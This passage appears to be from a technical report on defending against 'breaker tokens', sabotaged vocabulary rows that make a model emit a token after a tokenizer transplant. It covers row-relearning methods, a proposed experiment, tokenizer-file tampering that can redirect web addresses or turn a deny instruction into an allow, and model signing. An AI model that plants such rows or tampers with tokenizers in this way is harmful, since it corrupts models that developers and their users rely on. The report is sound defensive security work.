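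| New rows | Medical tests (8 models) | Correct definitions (8 models) | French tests (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original tokenizer) | 66.5 | 95.8 | 73.2 |
| random numbers | 57.5 | 0.1 | 52.7 |
| average of pieces | 60.8 | 18.6 | 61.5 |
| next-token training | 63.0 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Token Distillation with next-token training | 64.7 | 83.3 | – |

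Dobler and colleagues did not test OMP, so the table can't show whether relearned rows are better or worse than transplanted ones. It does show how much performance a model loses if a new word's row is just the average of the rows for its pieces, especially when the model has to explain the word.

The main limitation of this method as a defence is that it produces no output rows, because the original model has no score for the new token to imitate. Dobler and colleagues suggest learning the output rows by next-token training, using another method for them, or setting them to zero. Hewitt's accident with GPT-2 shows that zero rows can be dangerous. If the new tokens are needed only in prompts, it is safer to block the model from generating them.

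One of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, also developed a fault much like a breaker token, without any attacker. This model shares one row between input and output. The method produced a new row with a very large length, and the model generated that token all the time. None of its definitions were correct. Its average on the multiple-choice medical tests was still 56.2%, above the 54.2% for averaged pieces, so those tests did not reveal the fault. Adding next-token training, with its weight scaled down to match the other objective, fixed the fault and raised the share of correct definitions to 79.5%. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that next-token training can restrain such a row. The instruction-tuned version did not have this problem.

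Token Distillation also works less well for short fragments such as "ed" or "fer", which have many meanings, and it can't help with words that the receiving model doesn't understand when they are split into pieces. A full transplant brings in thousands of fragments, for which Dobler and colleagues recommend a different method. Token Distillation still worked well for 5,000 French tokens that included fragments, when they used 100 passages per token. Llama 3 8B scored 72.2% on the French tests, practically the same as with its original tokenizer.

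### Predicting rows with a hypernetwork

A hypernetwork is a network that produces weights for another network. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024) trains one to produce the embedding rows for any tokenizer, an approach known as ZeTT. Each training step builds a new tokenizer from strings that are frequent in a sample of text, with some random noise in the choice. The hypernetwork predicts rows for that tokenizer, and training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the language model predicts text well with those rows.

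The donor supplies only its list of tokens, so its vectors can't carry sabotage across. But the developer has to trust the hypernetwork or train one. After 39 hours of training, the hypernetwork took Goddard and Fernandes Neto two minutes to apply to Llama 3 1B.

Reports of ZeTT's quality differ. With Qwen 2.5's vocabulary in Llama 3 1B, Goddard and Fernandes Neto measured MMLU scores of 26.3% for ZeTT and 36.4% for OMP. Training on two billion tokens raised ZeTT's score to 31.5%, still well below OMP's. Dobler and colleagues found ZeTT much stronger in their medical tests, where it beat next-token training on all three models with an available hypernetwork and came within about one point of Token Distillation. They added a limited number of whole English words, which is easier than replacing a vocabulary. On French words, a hypernetwork trained on English and code did worse than next-token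 training.

The training objective may account for part of the weakness. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes hypernetworks that learn to imitate the original model's behaviour. In one transfer, this raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 67.5% to 74.0%.

### An experiment to compare the options

Liu and colleagues released no finished breaker tokens, but other researchers can rebuild them for a test using the released optimisation framework. Two good small pairs to start with are Qwen2-0.5B with Ministral-3B's vocabulary, where the token ruined perplexity, and Gemma-2-2B with Qwen3-0.6B's, where perplexity hardly changed. They would also need a token aimed at a single subject, and a clean transplant of each pair to measure the loss of quality.

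The gradient formula and the limits on averages lead to these predictions:

| Treatment of the new rows | Token aimed at the average hidden state | Token aimed at one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transplanted rows on general text | becomes rarer with more training | stays frequent on that subject |
| The same, with text on that subject added | becomes rarer with more training | becomes rarer with more training |
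| Average of all rows | in at most about 0.2% of responses | in at most about 0.2% of responses |
| Average of the token's pieces | no more probable than its pieces on average | no more probable than its pieces on average |
| Token Distillation for input rows, next-token training for output rows, starting from the pieces | rare | rare |

For each treatment, the researchers should record both the token's emission rate and its mean probability per position. The prompts should include news summaries and article continuations, where LoRA did worst. Even if 3,000 responses contain no breaker token, the emission rate could be as high as 0.13%, the upper end of the 95% interval used earlier. The researchers should also repeat the measurements after different amounts of training because, based on the table of training steps, short and long runs could lead to opposite conclusions.

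A separate set of prompts should contain the breaker token's text, to test the input row. Half of the training runs should include that text and half should omit it. If the formula is right, only the runs that include it will repair a separate input row, even if the token has disappeared from the output in all the runs.

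## Checking where vocabulary changes come from

The attacker only adds a token to a copy of a public model, so a developer who has the publisher's original release can find the addition by comparing the two, without any statistics. This would have exposed the breaker tokens in all 65 pairs of models on which Liu and colleagues tested OMP. The method fails if there is no original that the developer trusts. It also can't show whether an addition is harmful, which matters because developers often choose a donor because of the tokens that someone has added to it.

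### Comparing a copy with the original release

Suppose a publisher's model has 100,000 tokens, numbered from 0 to 99,999, with separate input and output rows. Someone republishes the model, supposedly just to offer it in a more convenient file format. A developer downloads both versions and compares them:

| Part of the model | Original | Republished copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer entries | 100,000 | 100,001 | token number 100,000 is new |
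| Input rows | 100,000 | 100,001 | one new row, all others identical |
| Output rows | 100,000 | 100,001 | one new row, all others identical |
| Remaining weights | – | – | none |

A new file format doesn't require a new token, so the developer has no reason to accept this one. Deleting the token would leave exactly the original model, so it is simpler to discard the copy and use the original as the donor.

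Comparing vocabulary sizes can miss a sabotaged token. Many vocabularies contain placeholders that the publisher reserved for later use, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could overwrite one of these instead of adding a token. The vocabulary would then stay the same size, and no extra file would appear. They conclude that "file-based auditing alone would not detect it", which is true if the audit checks only file names and token counts. Comparing every row with the original would still reveal the change.

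The developer should also compare the rows for tokens that the donor shares with the receiving model. The transplant tool doesn't build new rows for these tokens, but it uses them as anchors. A change to one anchor's donor row can therefore alter the weights for many new tokens.

An exact match is too strict a standard if the copy stores its weights at lower precision, because rounding changes almost every number. Converting 32-bit numbers to the common bfloat16 format changes each one by at most about 0.4%, so rounding alone can't explain a row that differs by much more. Full fine-tuning is harder to account for because it can change every row by a different amount, which might make an overwritten placeholder difficult to distinguish from a row changed by training.

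### Tampering with the tokenizer file

File comparisons also catch a simpler kind of sabotage, in which the attacker leaves the vectors alone and changes which text belongs to which token number. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, showed that changing the text of a single token can alter a model's output. The model still predicts the same token number, but the tokenizer converts it into different text. This is especially dangerous when the model's output controls other software, because the changed text can redirect a web address or replace a command. Divyanshu found the method works with three common model file formats.

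*Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, describes the same fault and its counterpart on the input side. If the altered file gives one word another word's number, the model can process an instruction to deny access as an instruction to allow it. Common tokenizer software does not enforce a one-to-one match between texts and numbers.

Without the original file, a developer can still check whether any two words share a number. This check would miss two words that have swapped numbers, as well as the changes in Divyanshu's demonstrations, where the altered entry still had a unique number.

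The two kinds of sabotage call for different checks:

| | Altered tokenizer file | Sabotaged row |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | the text or number of an entry | the vector of an added token |
| Where the fault appears | in the altered model itself | in the receiving model, after a transplant |
| Check for duplicate numbers | finds some cases | finds nothing |
| Check of the new tokens' scores | unlikely to find it | can find it in the receiving model |
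| Comparison with a trusted original | finds it | finds it |

Divyanshu notes that fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so later training doesn't repair an altered file. A transplant that adopts the donor's whole tokenizer would also copy the altered text.

Divyanshu recommends checking the tokenizer's integrity before deployment and signing the entire model package. NVIDIA recommends tracking tokenizer versions, auditing them, and checking their integrity at runtime. A single check after the download is not enough, because an attacker with access to the developer's computer could alter the stored copy later. NVIDIA also advises logging token numbers as well as text. From text alone, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model or the tokenizer caused a strange answer. Logged token numbers would also let a developer count how often each new token appears in service.

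### How model signing works

A cryptographic signature lets a developer check a download without a second copy to compare it with. Google (2023) proposed signing models so that users could detect when a model hub, or someone who had broken into it, had replaced a model with another. It also expected signatures to expose attacks like PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security company republished an altered version of a public model. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' scenario does much the same.

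The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since developed tools and a standard format for this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), announced the tools in April 2025. The format, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS, followed in June, when Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described its contents. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

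1. The publisher computes a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key.
3. The developer checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
4. The developer computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

One signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this over separate signatures, which are harder to verify and could let the files become inconsistent with each other. In the example with 100,001 tokens, adding the token changes both the tokenizer file and the file with the embedding rows, so neither would match the original publisher's manifest.

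The third step is essential because the attacker can produce a valid signature for his altered copy with his own key. IBM guards against this by instructing users who verify its Granite models to specify the IBM identity that must have signed the models. IBM still labels the feature experimental.

OMS manifests also let developers verify only the files they use, which saves time with large models. Before a transplant, the files they verify have to include the tokenizer and the embedding tables. Developers should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list. Liu and colleagues' research code, for example, records the breaker token in a separate file for added tokens, and a check of only the listed files could miss that file.

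### Who checks the signatures

The person who downloads a model usually has to check it. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the verification themselves.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the integration of OMS into Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, as complete, whereas HiddenLayer writes that Kaggle is "actively adopting" it. Google (2025) also planned to build signing into the process of uploading a model to a hub. This would make signatures more common, but a signature made at upload mainly shows which account uploaded the files. An attacker who uploads a sabotaged copy from his own account would also receive one.

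Hubs' other security checks cover different problems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares several hubs and finds active, documented security measures only at Hugging Face. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and dangerous content in pickle files, which can run code when opened. It labels models that pass as "Safe". A sabotaged row contains only numbers, with no code to detect, so the label is not evidence that a vocabulary is sound.

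There is no indication that transplant tools check signatures either, so a developer has to verify the files before starting the tool. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying them right after the download and ideally again just before loading. The developer should then give the tool the path to the verified files on disk, because a tool given only the model's name might download a newer version that nobody has checked.

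A transplant produces a new model that neither original signature covers. The Coalition for Secure AI wants anyone who alters a model to sign the result and pass on the information they verified about its sources. For a transplant, a useful record would contain the hashes of the donor and receiving models, and the tool's version and settings. OMP involves no randomness, so anyone repeating the transplant should get the same rows, apart from tiny rounding differences. A match would confirm where the new rows came from, but not that they are safe, because repeating the transplant would also reproduce any breaker token.

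Such records would also make it easier to compare vocabularies. The Coalition describes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the first, a signature covers only the finished files. At the second, it links the model to the signed models it was made from, so a developer can find the right original to compare it with. The third adds structured information about how the model was made, which software can check against an organisation's rules.

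### Signed lists of approved tokens

Many developers need tokens that the original model lacks. They could keep a signed list of approved additions and remove every other new token from the donor before the transplant. For each token, the list should contain its exact text, its ID, whether it is a special token, and a hash of each of its rows. If the list contained only the text, an attacker could replace an approved token's row and still pass the check.

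The OMS format could hold a signed list of approved vocabulary rows. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, they described an optional section for custom information that the tools did not yet support. The Coalition for Secure AI also envisages signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. Nobody seems to have published or tested a signed list of vocabulary rows.

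The protection depends on what the signer checked before approving a token. The signer has to test the new row in the receiving model, and the result applies only to that model. Liu and colleagues took two breaker tokens designed for Gemma-2-2B and transplanted each into a model for which it was not designed. The figures are for the prompt set where the token was most frequent:

| Donor | Emission rate in Gemma-2-2B | Other receiving model | Emission rate there |
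|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 77% | Ministral-3B | 76% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 88% | Gemma-3-1B | 30% |

The second token became much rarer in the new model, but a token could also become more frequent. Each approval should therefore name the receiving model, the transplant method and its settings. If the list also includes a hash of the row the tool produced during the test, a developer can check whether a later transplant produced the same row.

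Comparing the donor with its original limits how many tokens need thorough testing. Suppose someone has added 5,000 French tokens to a model with 100,000. If the developer trusts the original and all its rows are unchanged, that person could have sabotaged only the 5,000 additions. The developer still has to check the other new rows for ordinary transplant faults, but can test the additions more thoroughly.

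### Sabotaged rows with a valid signature

A malicious publisher can sign a model that contains a sabotaged row, and the signature will still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. Its remedy for a false claim is for users to stop trusting the signer. Losing that trust would harm an established company's reputation, but an attacker can open a new account after each discovery.

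Honest publishers can also sign a sabotaged row by mistake, since someone inside the organisation might alter the files between training and signing. The Coalition therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that a change between the two signatures can be detected. An outsider could also steal the signing key. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools that OMS supports, reduces this risk by tying signatures to a developer's login instead of a long-lived key. However, an attacker who takes over the login could presumably still sign files.

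In all these cases the official release contains the sabotage, so comparing a download with that release finds nothing. Comparing it with the publisher's previous release might help if the token was added between the two versions, but honest publishers also add tokens, as Liquid AI did. An unexpected token is suspicious in a simple re-upload, but thousands of new tokens are normal in a model that someone has extended for a new language.

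The names of the added tokens are little help in finding a sabotaged one, because the attacker can name a breaker token with an ordinary French word. Strange names are equally poor evidence of sabotage, because vocabularies that nobody has tampered with are also full of word fragments and unused placeholders.
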